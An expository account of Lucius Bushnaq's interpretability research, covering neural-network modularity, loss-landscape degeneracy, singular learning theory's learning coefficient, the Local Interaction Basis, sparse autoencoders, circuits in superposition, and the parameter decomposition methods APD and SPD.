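# Lucius Bushnaq on loss-landscape degeneracy and parameter decomposition

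## Modular networks and degenerate loss landscapes, 2022 to May 2024

Lucius Bushnaq works on interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their answers. He worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Lee Sharkey, who cofounded Apollo, also moved to Goodfire and now heads a team there that breaks network weights into parts, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. Bushnaq posts much of his thinking on the forum LessWrong, where he calls himself an "AI notkilleveryoneism researcher", a half-joking label for people who worry that AI could end humanity.

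A neural network's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the network computes. Its *activations* are the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. A simple layer multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A *feature* is a variable that the network represents, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel, and it often corresponds to a direction in the activations, spread over many neurons. Training reduces the *loss*, a measure of the network's error. The *loss landscape* is the loss as a function of all the parameters, a surface over a space with one dimension for each weight.

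Much of this landscape is flat. If you double every weight going into a ReLU neuron and halve every weight going out, the network computes exactly the same function. *Degeneracy* means that many parameter settings produce the same, or nearly the same, behaviour. It makes a network's mechanisms harder to work out from its weights, because the weights are partly arbitrary. A question from biology led Bushnaq to treat degeneracy as a central obstacle.

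### Why some systems have parts

In 2022 Bushnaq joined a team at the AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, with Callum McDougall and a third member who posts as Avery. Their mentor, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, was looking for "selection theorems", which are results about what kind of system a process such as evolution or gradient descent tends to produce. McDougall (2022) collected the team's posts as *Selection Theorems*, and the work continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

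A system is *modular*, roughly, if each of its parts interacts a great deal within itself and much less with the others, like an animal's heart and liver. Neural networks that researchers train with genetic algorithms, which simulate evolution, tend to end up with everything connected to everything, but networks trained by gradient descent apparently show some modular structure. The team wanted to know what causes this difference.

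The dominant explanation in biology was "modularly varying goals", which Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005. Suppose the environment keeps changing, but only in one respect at a time, so that the terrain might shift while the food stays the same. A creature with separate machinery for terrain and food then has to adapt only one part. The team restated this in terms of search. If one module holds a tenth of the parameters and a change affects only that module, the optimiser has a tenth as many dimensions to explore.

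To make that precise, they had to define a modular change. They proposed that a switch from loss L₁ to loss L₂ is modular if some network does well on L₁, some network does well on L₂, and the two differ only in the parameters of a single submodule. A commenter soon raised an objection, which the team accepted. Large networks often need only about a tenth of their parameters for a task, so calling that tenth the submodule makes every switch modular.

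McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq could not reproduce the experimental result of Kashtan and Alon, who had evolved tiny networks to recognise patterns on a retina four pixels wide and two high. In the original experiment, networks evolved with the fixed goal "a pattern on the left and one on the right" were not modular. When the goal alternated every few training cycles between "left and right" and "left or right", Kashtan and Alon reported two clean modules, one per side, plus a small final stage for the logic. In the replication, neither the fixed nor the alternating goal produced modular networks, over a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies. The replication was not exact (it used a simpler rule to choose parents and skipped a companion experiment on logic circuits), but an effect as general as the theory needs should survive those differences.

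Their best guess was that repeatedly switching between the same two goals selects for networks tuned to that one switch, and a non-modular network can be tuned that way as well as a modular one. They proposed drawing each new goal from a large family with shared subtasks and never repeating one. They also considered connection costs a serious rival explanation. In 2013, Jeff Clune and colleagues had obtained modules on the same retina task by penalising connections, without switching goals, and those networks then adapted faster when the goal changed.

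The team also needed a way to measure modularity. The usual measure, the Q score from graph theory, compares the connections inside each group of neurons with what random wiring would give. But the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much signal passes through it, since two strong connections can cancel. The team wanted to count the bits exchanged between parts of the network instead. Mutual information, the number of bits that two variables share, doesn't measure this exchange. If one half of a network counts ducks and the other counts shadows, and ducks cast most of the shadows, the halves share many bits without exchanging any. So the team proposed overwriting the activations of one part with values it takes on other inputs, and recording how another part responds. One would then compute this exchange for every split of the network in two, take the split with the smallest exchange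 as the modules, and divide the average exchange by that minimum to get a score. They had no proof that this was right, had tried it only on a thought experiment about coin tosses, and knew that it would take far too much computation on a real network. They had also begun to doubt that modules consist of neurons, and to suspect that directions in activation space were the better unit.

The team was motivated in this work by a hope about alignment, that an agent's goals might form a separate module. To test this, one could train an agent in a small two-dimensional world on many objectives that require the same navigation skills, and see whether a slot for the objective appears. In the most ambitious version, researchers would find the goal module while the agent was still weak, freeze the module's parameters, and train the rest of the agent up to superintelligence. The team said they highly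 doubted this would work and offered it to illustrate why the foundations matter.

The team took the natural abstraction hypothesis from Wentworth. It holds that low-dimensional summaries capture most of how one part of the world affects the rest, and that a wide variety of minds will settle on the same summaries. The team read those summaries as the interfaces between parts of the environment that can vary separately, and made what they called a naive guess that abstractions in a network might literally be its modules. Bushnaq later objected, in a comment that seems to answer an essay of Wentworth's on how science copes with too many variables, that finding the relevant variables is only a start. Someone who knows which dozen quantities to hold fixed so that a sled always goes at the same speed still needs Newton's laws and a theory of friction to predict its speed when those quantities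 change.

### From broad basins to the learning coefficient

In the last post of the modularity sequence, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) claimed that for a network with perfect training loss, the number and size of its independent features determine how broad its basin in the loss landscape is. Many people suspected that solutions in broad basins generalise better to new data, and broad basins are presumably also easier for training to reach.

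The argument uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the basin. In the toy network f(x) = Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos x, the derivatives with respect to the three parameters are 1, x and cos x. Each entry of the Hessian is, up to a constant, the sum over the training data of a product of two of these derivatives. If the three functions are linearly independent on the data, all three curvatures are positive. With only two training inputs, the functions cannot be linearly independent, so at least one direction is flat. Fewer independent features therefore mean a broader basin.

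One critic complained that "feature" here meant little more than an entry in a gradient, and that the calculation would work for almost any smooth function, so it could hardly reveal much about neural networks in particular. That seems fair. There is also a technical weakness, which a reply under the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* illustrates with the losses w⁴, w⁶ and w⁸. All three have zero second derivative at their minimum, so their Hessians are identical there, but the basin gets broader as the power increases.

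Singular learning theory (SLT), developed by Sumio Watanabe, handles such cases. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter region whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. The *learning coefficient* λ measures how fast that volume shrinks as ε does:

λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε · d log V(ε) / dε

V(ε) scales roughly as ε^λ. For one parameter with loss w², the region is an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. For two parameters with loss w₁² + w₂², it is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Each parameter with a quadratic effect adds 1/2 to λ and each parameter with no effect adds 0, so in these simple cases 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss. For losses of w⁴, w⁶ and w⁸, λ is 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8.

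Watanabe showed that 2λ should replace the raw parameter count in the Bayesian Information Criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models by fit and size. This helps explain how a network with more parameters than training examples can still generalise. SLT also predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour solutions with low λ. Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, so applying this prediction to real networks is partly a guess. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) provides some supporting evidence, reporting that networks which overfit and generalise badly lie in smaller low-loss regions. Bushnaq later used the learning coefficient to connect SLT to algorithmic information theory, the study of program length.

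### Counting the parameters that matter

By May 2024, Bushnaq's work on modularity had merged with his work on loss-landscape geometry. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proposed removing whatever in a network's description depends on an arbitrary choice of parameters. According to its contribution statement, Bushnaq developed the ideas with help from Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni, and Mendel led the writing.

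Their first job was to adapt λ, because the standard version measures the wrong thing for this purpose. Two networks can have the same average loss while making different mistakes, and an interpretability researcher does not want to count them as one. Real networks are also rarely at an exact minimum of the training loss. The *behavioural loss* fixes both problems. It ignores the correct answers and measures how far a network with altered parameters θ departs from the original network with parameters θ*:

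L_B(θ) = average over the training data of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

This loss is zero at θ* by construction, and zero elsewhere only if the outputs agree on every training input. It serves only to define a landscape, not to train a network.

The limit ε → 0 is also a problem because it counts only exact degeneracy. Trained networks contain half-formed, unnecessary parts. For example, removing some parts of a well-studied transformer that does modular addition improved its loss. Bushnaq and his co-authors therefore drop the limit and evaluate λ at a chosen loss scale ε, an idea they credit to Dmitry Vaintrob.

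Their toy example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, with c much smaller than 1. At large loss scales the w⁴ term dominates, the low-loss interval has length about 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is 1/4. At small scales the quadratic term takes over, the interval has length about 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) is 1/2. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the changeover comes at a loss of about c⁴, or 0.0001 for c = 0.1. (The paper prints c^(1/4), a slip.)

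The *effective parameter count* is then twice the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss at scale ε:

N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε)

In the toy example it rises from 1/2 to 1 as the scale shrinks. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network free of all arbitrary choices, and accurate up to noise of size ε, would need exactly N_eff(ε) parameters. They leave open how to choose ε. One suggestion is to train several copies of the network from different random starts and use the variation between them.

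### Three sources of degeneracy

The derivative of a network's output with respect to a single weight is the activation coming into that weight multiplied by the gradient passed back to the neuron it feeds. Regularities in either one make parameters redundant, which produces flat directions in the loss landscape.

One source of degeneracy is *dependent activations*. A layer with four inputs and three outputs has 12 weights. If the fourth input equals the sum of the first two on all the training data, then adding any number t to an output neuron's weights on inputs one and two, and subtracting t from its weight on input four, doesn't change the layer's outputs on that data. Because t can be different for each of the three output neurons, 3 of the 12 parameters are free and the effective count is 9. In general, every linear dependence among a layer's activations frees as many parameters as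 the next layer has neurons. Near-dependence also counts, because a direction in which the activations have typical size below √ε contributes nothing to the effective count at scale ε.

New data may break the pattern, and then the "free" weights would start to matter. The paper's answer is weight decay, the common practice of penalising large weights. It pushes weights on unused directions towards zero, so the network ignores variation it never met in training. This is reassuring for networks trained with weight decay, but it also shows how much the count depends on the dataset.

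*Dependent gradients* are the mirror image. If later layers respond only to the sum of two output neurons, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect downstream. In the 3-by-4 layer, one such dependence gives four flat directions, one per input. But these are flat only to second order. When the later layers are nonlinear, a long enough step along one can change the output, so four flat directions need not mean four free parameters.

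With *synchronised ReLUs*, the redundancy is in the network's operations. If two neurons are on for exactly the same training inputs, one can mix their incoming weights with an invertible matrix of non-negative entries and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. Every ReLU neuron already has one free parameter, from the doubling and halving described earlier, but a block of k synchronised neurons has up to k². A synchronised pair therefore has up to four, compared with two for an unsynchronised pair. If a whole layer is synchronised, its weight matrix and the next one collapse into a single matrix, and the layer adds essentially nothing to the effective parameter count. Attention heads with identical attention patterns behave similarly.

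Bushnaq and colleagues do not present this list as complete, and they derive most of it only for fully connected networks. The list is useful because they prove that, for degeneracy from dependent activations and synchronised neurons, one can choose new coordinates in which each lost parameter corresponds to at least one pair of directions in neighbouring layers that no longer interact. Removing this redundancy leaves a network with sparser interactions between layers. For practical use they proposed a different change of coordinates, the interaction basis, which worked on toy models but much less well on language models.

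### Are modular networks more degenerate?

The paper offers a possible answer to the 2022 question of why networks become modular. If modular networks have lower learning coefficients, and training favours low learning coefficients, then training favours modularity even without varying goals or connection costs.

It turns on whether free directions get in each other's way. With three parameters and the loss w₁², one can move w₂ and w₃ as far as one likes, separately or together, so two parameters are free. Now take two parameters and the loss w₁²w₂². From the point (0, 0) one can move along w₁ alone or w₂ alone at no cost, but moving both raises the loss. The zero-loss set is a cross, which is one-dimensional, so only one parameter is free although two directions looked free. (At a finite scale the answer is a little softer. Within the square from −1 to 1, the effective count at ε = 0.0001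 is about 0.82, and it creeps up to 1 as ε shrinks.)

If two modules share no variables, a free direction in one cannot interfere with a free direction in the other, so their free parameters add up. If the second module depends on variables computed in the first, this holds only for changes that do not affect those variables. Each such variable is a constraint that reduces the number of free parameters.

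The strength of a connection matters as well, and here the paper has a quantitative rule. A connection of weight w removes freedom in proportion to

1 − 2 · log w / log ε

for w between √ε and 1, and removes none below √ε. At a loss cutoff of 0.0001, a weight of 1 scores 1, a weight of 0.1 scores 1/2, and a weight of 0.01 scores zero. Two connections of 0.1 therefore tie modules together as much as one connection of 1, where simple addition would make them worth 0.2. One could search for modules by looking for the partition that minimises the sum of these logarithms. The rule assumes that the constraints are independent and that each would remove about the same amount of freedom at full strength; the authors call it a starting guess.

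The authors also admit a larger gap, which is that the calculation holds the parameters *between* the modules fixed. Letting those vary may open up further free directions, and nobody has worked out how many, or whether non-modular networks gain more from them. Most low-loss solutions to real tasks may also be non-modular, though the authors say they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have an advantage. Reuse might be one. A vision network that needs an edge detector for two tasks can either share one between them, which ties the tasks together, or use more parameters to build two.

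Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Daniel Filan and colleagues found in 2021 that trained image networks were more modular in their weights than comparable random networks, which fits the argument but also several others. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations* (2024) analyses a simpler case, linear autoencoders under biologically inspired constraints. In that case, the best representation is modular or mixed depending on the data, roughly on whether the underlying variables range over a full rectangle of combinations. A general tendency towards modularity may still exist, but the 2024 argument does not establish one.

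### What the Hessian can still tell

None of this is much use without a way to estimate λ. In August 2024 Bushnaq posted a proof that the Hessian, for all its faults, pins λ down to a range. For a network with d parameters whose Hessian at the minimum has rank r (the number of non-zero curvatures),

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

Bushnaq added the upper bound to a lower bound that was already known. At a minimum of the loss, a direction with zero curvature cannot have a cubic leading term, because the loss would then fall on one side. The direction can be at most as steep as a quartic, which adds a quarter to the upper bound. His first version had a 3 in place of the 4 until Vaintrob spotted the improvement.

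For the 12-weight layer with rank 9, the bounds put λ between 4.5 and 5.25, or the effective count between 9 and 10.5. The true effective count is 9, because the free directions are exactly free. The cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂² reaches the upper limit, because its Hessian at the origin is zero and λ is 1/2. The bounds are practical because one can find the number of zero eigenvalues without writing out the full matrix, but they are tight only when few eigenvalues are zero. A network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 10,000 could have an effective count anywhere from 10,000 to 505,000, and SLT leads one to expect such heavy degeneracy. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) estimate the coefficient itself for linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, image models and transformer language models.

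## From decomposing activations to decomposing parameters, May 2024 to January 2025

### The Local Interaction Basis

If dependent activations and dependent gradients hide a network's structure, as the degeneracy theory proposed, then removing both should leave features that interact sparsely. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues tested this on two toy models and two language models in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). Bushnaq led the theory and coordinated the team, and Stefan Heimersheim and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill ran the main experiments.

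The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is a new set of coordinates for the activations of each layer. It assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, a deliberate departure from the direction most of the field was taking. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards, because each layer's coordinates depend on those of the next.

Within a layer, the method begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the rest so that each has variance one, which is known as whitening. Next comes the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to these whitened activations on input x. The method computes

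M = average over the data of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

and takes the eigenvectors of M as the new directions. (They are also the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix.) Each eigenvalue measures how strongly its direction affects the next layer. LIB drops directions with eigenvalues near zero and scales the others by the square root of theirs. Suppose the next layer reads only the sum of two whitened activations. Then J = (1, 1) on every input, all four entries of M are 1, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. LIB keeps the sum and discards the difference, even though the difference varies just as much.

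The team then drew an interaction graph, with features as nodes and edges between features in neighbouring layers. They computed each edge's strength with integrated gradients, which adds up the later feature's sensitivity to the earlier one as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. To find modules, they ran a clustering algorithm on the logarithms of these strengths, following the rule from the degeneracy paper. They also deleted edges, weakest first, to see how few the network needs. They used plain PCA as the baseline.

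One toy model was a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which such networks do using sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies. Across five training runs, the team found 14 PCA directions in the middle layer that seemed to have no effect on later computation, compared with 3 LIB directions. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep 99.9% accuracy across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the following layer in only three. LIB features did not consistently follow a single wave more closely than PCA features did. In one hand-picked network, the modules found by clustering mostly matched separate frequencies, but this did not happen reliably.

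LIB did better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The five networks were only about 47% accurate, but LIB gave sparser interactions than PCA in every layer of all of them. In the network the team studied most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of full accuracy. LIB also put the distinction between animals and vehicles into a single direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. Given one animal and one vehicle, the final layer's direction alone ranked them correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the whole network. When the researchers overwrote the direction with its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the network uses this direction.

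The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT2-small, which has 85 million parameters, one can delete 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis before the loss rises by 0.1, and LIB's advantage over PCA was small and noisy. The first four LIB directions tracked a word's position in the text. Most of the others the team examined had no clear meaning, and they found no modules. On Tinystories-1M, a much smaller model, LIB was consistently sparser than PCA in the attention and fully connected layers, possibly because the team could use more data. But they judged that even raising the share of deletable interactions in GPT2-small from 80% to 90% would not make a qualitatively different analysis possible.

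Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB in its current form does not work for large language models, and they suspected that the cause was its assumption that features do not outnumber dimensions. The degeneracy theory doesn't need that assumption, so the result does not refute it, but the theory still had no practical success on a language model.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they optimise

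*Superposition* drops the suspect assumption. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once, because nearly perpendicular directions interfere only a little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation vector from a few of them. Its usual training loss is

‖a − â‖² + φ‖c‖₁

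where a is the activation vector, â is the reconstruction, and c lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The second term adds up those strengths and so pushes most of them to zero.

This objective rewards a direction for explaining variance in the activations, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed a remedy at Apollo. (The authors are Dan Braun, Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and Lee Sharkey. Bushnaq is not one of them.) They insert the reconstruction back into the frozen network, let the later layers run, and compare the resulting prediction ŷ with the original prediction y:

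KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖c‖₁

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The SAE has to preserve the activations' effect on the network's output, but it no longer has to copy the activations themselves.

In GPT2-small, an ordinary SAE that raised the model's loss by 0.145 used 69.4 active features per token on average, while an end-to-end SAE with almost the same effect on the loss used 27.5. With the same number of active features, end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary ones. End-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but bigger dictionaries or more data did not noticeably improve the ordinary SAEs.

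However, the end-to-end SAE can produce the right output through different computations in the later layers, and its activations there matched the originals much less closely. A variant that also penalises mismatches in later layers largely fixed this, using 36.8 active features for a loss increase of 0.125. Automated scoring found the variant's features at least as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. Much of what an ordinary SAE learns therefore seems to matter little to the network.

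### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025 Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai generalized this in a LessWrong post, arguing that interpretability may be doomed if it decomposes each layer's activations in isolation, because it will find *features of the activations* and miss the *features of the model*. Features of the activations are those that describe a layer's statistics most briefly, while features of the model are the ones its own computations use. One way to define the features of the model is as the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. The post gives four examples of how the two kinds of features can differ.

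Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on some complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. Someone studying the activations will find the curve and may think it is important, even though the model doesn't use it. Any realistic dataset contains many regularities that a finite model has not learned, and many of them will show up in its activations.

Even when the model does use a curve, the SAE's dictionary can be wrong. For example, a one-dimensional curve might wind through ten dimensions. An SAE might represent it with 500 directions, each covering a short stretch, while the model uses 100, spaced widely along most of the curve and very closely along the few stretches that matter for later computation. Identifying those stretches requires examining that later computation.

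The third example has four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Later layers use colour and shape separately, so the model's features are red, blue, square and circle. An SAE with four dictionary entries could learn these features, and two would be active for each object. It could also learn one entry per object, and only one would be active. The penalty on strengths also favours this second dictionary. If each colour and shape is a perpendicular direction of length one, the penalty for a red square is 1 + 1 = 2 with the first dictionary and √2, about 1.4, with the second. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the SAE learns the second, which doesn't match the model's features. Anything in the next layer that responds to red then needs a connection from "red square" and another from "red circle". With ten colours and ten shapes, it would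 need ten connections instead of one.

SAEs do not always merge features like this. If three colours and three shapes could be active together, the separate dictionary would use six entries and the merged one nine, and the SAE would learn the separate one. But the model might be using the merged features, because they suit its later computations. A commenter observed that one could notice the product structure from the activations alone. The authors agreed, but answered that the structure could be present in the activations without the model using it.

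The last example concerns by-products of computation. A layer of ten ReLU neurons can approximate x² by adding up ten bent lines. The next layer uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum that approximates x², but the activations alone don't distinguish it from the other nine. In a network this small, one can find it by looking at the outgoing weights, but that no longer works once many such circuits share neurons.

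### Circuits in superposition

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) had described how such sharing could work. Earlier theory covered storing many variables in few dimensions and computing simple logic gates on them. Bushnaq and Mendel packed T arbitrary small networks into one large network, provided only k of them are active on any input.

Each small network gets its own random subspace of the large network's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each small neuron gets roughly log M copies, spread among the M neurons of a large layer, and averaging the copies recovers its value. A large neuron shared by two active small networks will give a wrong value, but if few small networks are active, most copies are still right. The subspaces cause more serious noise because they cannot all be perpendicular, so active small networks interfere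 with the inputs of the others. Keeping this noise small takes about kTn parameters, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of each small network. The number of small networks that the large one can hold therefore grows with its number of weights rather than its number of neurons.

The error calculation for several layers turned out to be wrong, because noise in the original design builds up too fast. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, repaired it with a changed construction. They found that a network with D neurons per layer can run at most about

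T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

circuits of width d when z are active at once, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With D = 10,000 and d = z = 10, that allows 10,000 circuits, against 1,000 if every circuit had neurons of its own. The largest errors do not appear until the second layer, when noise that leaked into idle circuits flows back into the active ones. Toy models with one layer can therefore miss the main difficulty.

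In Bushnaq and Chughtai's version of the example, a layer of 40,000 neurons runs 80,000 circuits like the one for x², each using ten neurons. Every circuit occupies a ten-dimensional subspace that overlaps with others, and perhaps one direction in each matters. An SAE would break these subspaces into many directions. These might look meaningful, because they fire on roughly the right inputs, but interact with the next layer in ways that make no sense. It is uncertain whether trained networks work like this. Bushnaq and Mendel designed their construction to make proofs easy, and said that real networks probably don't work exactly this way.

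### Are readable concepts enough?

Some commenters accepted the examples but not the pessimistic conclusion. One argued that it is useful to know that a model represents "red" and "square", even if the SAE's feature is "red square". The commenter reasoned that the only red things in the example are red squares and red circles, so their combined effect on later layers gives the effect of red. On this view, the model has its own language anyway, and the researcher's job is to translate it into ours. The commenter also thought that end-to-end SAEs could deal with the unused regularities.

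Bushnaq replied that most of these defences apply equally well to the raw neurons. Neurons represent the activations with no error, which no SAE does, and every feature of the model is some combination of them. If having the right information in a different breakdown were enough, nobody would need an SAE. The whole task is to work out the model's features from its later computations, and a method that depends on those computations no longer interprets activations in isolation.

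The commenter answered that SAE features at least sometimes have recognisable meanings, while neurons do not. That seems a fair answer for someone who only wants to know which concepts are present, but a weak one for understanding how the model computes. Bushnaq and Chughtai thought that even a monitoring tool could mislead if its features had no clean causal link to the model's structure. They agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why they wrote "may be".

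One possible solution they listed was to decompose the weights directly. A commenter argued that this approach is also limited, because the same weights can be safe for one classification task and unsafe for another, so a researcher still has to know what the categories stand for.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Two observations in *Circuits in Superposition* made decomposing the weights look promising. First, a network in that construction cannot implement more distinct operations than it has parameters, so there is no superposition in parameter space. Second, the large network's parameter vector is a sum of vectors, one for each small network. In Filan's *41* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Sharkey says the method that followed combined Bushnaq's ideas about a foundation for decomposing networks with Sharkey's own dissatisfaction with SAEs.

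In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It combines all the network's weights into one long vector θ* and learns a set of *parameter components* P₁, P₂, …, vectors of the same length that are each meant to be one mechanism. If a language model stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, Braun and colleagues expect a single direction in parameter space to hold that fact. Removing that direction should change the output only when the model uses the fact.

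The components should be faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful means that they add up to the original weights, and the loss for this is the mean squared difference between θ* and the sum of all P_c. Minimal means that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. If κ(x) is the sum of the components selected for input x, the loss is

D(f_θ*(x), f_κ(x)(x))

the distance between the output of the full network and the output of a network with only those components. Simple means that each component uses little machinery, which the authors measure by rank, the number of independent directions a matrix reads from. Rank has no useful gradient, so they penalise the singular values λ of the selected components instead, through the sum of |λ|^p with p between 0 and 1.

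If any of these requirements were dropped, a useless decomposition could satisfy the rest. Treating the whole network as one component is faithful and requires only one component per input, but that component is not simple. Treating each weight as a component makes the components simple, but most inputs would need a great many of them. Faithfulness guards against *feature splitting*, in which a larger SAE dictionary keeps dividing features into finer ones. An SAE can always add dictionary entries, whereas APD's components must still sum to the same weights. By the same reasoning, APD should find separate colour and shape mechanisms in the earlier example if the network has them.

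APD uses gradients to select components, because the ideal method, deleting every combination of them and watching the output, would take far too many runs. It runs the network on an input, computes how each output would respond to small changes in the weights, and takes the inner product of that gradient with each component. The result is an *attribution*, an estimate of how much the component matters to the output on this input. APD keeps the components with the largest attributions, k per input on average across a batch, and runs the network again with only those. Training then adjusts the components so that the second output matches the first.

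### What APD recovered

The team tested APD on three toy models. The first squeezes a handful of sparse inputs through a narrow layer and reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

When one input is active, only its column of W matters, so the columns are the natural mechanisms. APD recovered them for 5 inputs in 2 dimensions and for 40 inputs in 10 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between each column and its best-matching component was 0.998 in the small case and 0.996 in the larger one, where 1 is perfect alignment. The components were 89% and 93.5% of the correct length, respectively. Standard factorisation by singular value decomposition could not have recovered all the columns, because it yields at most two components for a 2-by-5 matrix.

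The second model has 100 inputs and only 50 neurons, and learns to output x + ReLU(x) for each input. The authors called this "compressed computation". APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used roughly the same neurons as the original network uses for that function. When the authors removed half the components at random, the output barely changed if they spared the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply otherwise. Some components also carried part of a second function. The third model splits the 50 neurons between two layers. APD again found components for single functions, which spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

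Later work has partly undermined the compressed-computation result. A naive solution that computes 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignores the rest has a loss of about 0.083 per input. The trained network did better, apparently by computing more functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), from a team that APD co-author Heimersheim supervised, attributes the advantage to an unintended feature of the design. The network embeds its inputs in random directions that are not quite perpendicular, so the residual stream mixes them slightly, and the trained neurons exploit that mixing. When the team removed the mixing, the network no longer beat the naive solution. When they continued training an already trained network on clean data, its loss immediately rose to the naive level or above.

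APD may still have described this network correctly, since its components matched the way the network used its neurons. But the experiment is no longer evidence that APD can separate computations in superposition, and the two-layer model, which has the same design, presumably shares the problem. Bushnaq and his co-authors had suspected that the phenomenon might differ from computation in superposition, so they gave it a new term. In July 2026 other researchers removed the residual connection and, following a comment by Bushnaq, penalised the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well, so it is a proper test for decomposition methods.

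### Cost and sensitivity

APD in this form was usable only on toy models. Each component can have as many numbers as the whole network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the parameter count. For GPT2-small, that would be about 7 × 10¹⁵ numbers. Bushnaq and his coauthors expected to need much less memory by restricting components to low rank and few layers.

APD also needed extensive tuning. Sharkey told Filan that the team chose k by searching for the value that recovered the mechanisms they already knew were there, which nobody can do for a real language model. With the wrong number of components, APD sometimes missed features and sometimes failed altogether. Its gradient-based attributions can also understate a component's importance. If an attention head already puts almost all its weight on one word, small changes to its parameters have almost no effect, so the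 attribution is close to zero even though deleting the component would change the output a lot.

Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, because the same mechanism can count as more complex when spread over two layers than when contained in one. Braun and colleagues speculated that a version of the learning coefficient might be a better measure, which would reconnect the method to the degeneracy theory.

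Sharkey said he had not made up his mind about whether a real network has one correct decomposition. Perhaps even a network designed by hand has no ground truth, only explanations that are shorter and simpler than others. APD's objective makes sense either way, but without a ground truth, "features of the model" would mean the best available description of its computation, so the features could change with the measure of simplicity. The next method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, kept the basic approach and was more scalable, according to Goodfire.

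## Parameter decomposition of a language model, June 2025 to October 2026

### Rank-one pieces and random masks

In June 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which needs far less memory than APD and does not require anyone to choose how many components stay active. It splits each weight matrix W into *subcomponents*, which are matrices of rank one:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

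Subcomponent c measures how far the incoming activations point along v_c and outputs that amount in the direction u_c. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for a full-sized component. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Larger mechanisms are groups of subcomponents that are active together.

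SPD also replaces APD's gradient estimates with actual ablations. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* g on each input. If g is 0, removing the subcomponent should not change the output; if g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay as it is. SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 0.4 therefore gets a mask somewhere between 0.4 and 1. Training makes the masked network match the original's output while keeping the importances as low as possible, and the subcomponents still have to add up to the original weights.

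The random masks keep SPD from preferring a false decomposition that needs fewer active subcomponents. For example, a matrix that copies a two-dimensional input unchanged should be split into two subcomponents, and most inputs need both. It could instead be split into eight, spread evenly over a half-circle, each copying only the part of the input along its own direction. The importance networks would then switch on only the one that lines up with the input. The eight add up to four times the original matrix, but filler subcomponents that never count as important can subtract the excess. If SPD always removed everything unimportant, this decomposition would score better than the correct one. With random masks, the unimportant directions and the filler are partly on, and the output can be anywhere from −2 to 4 times its correct size.

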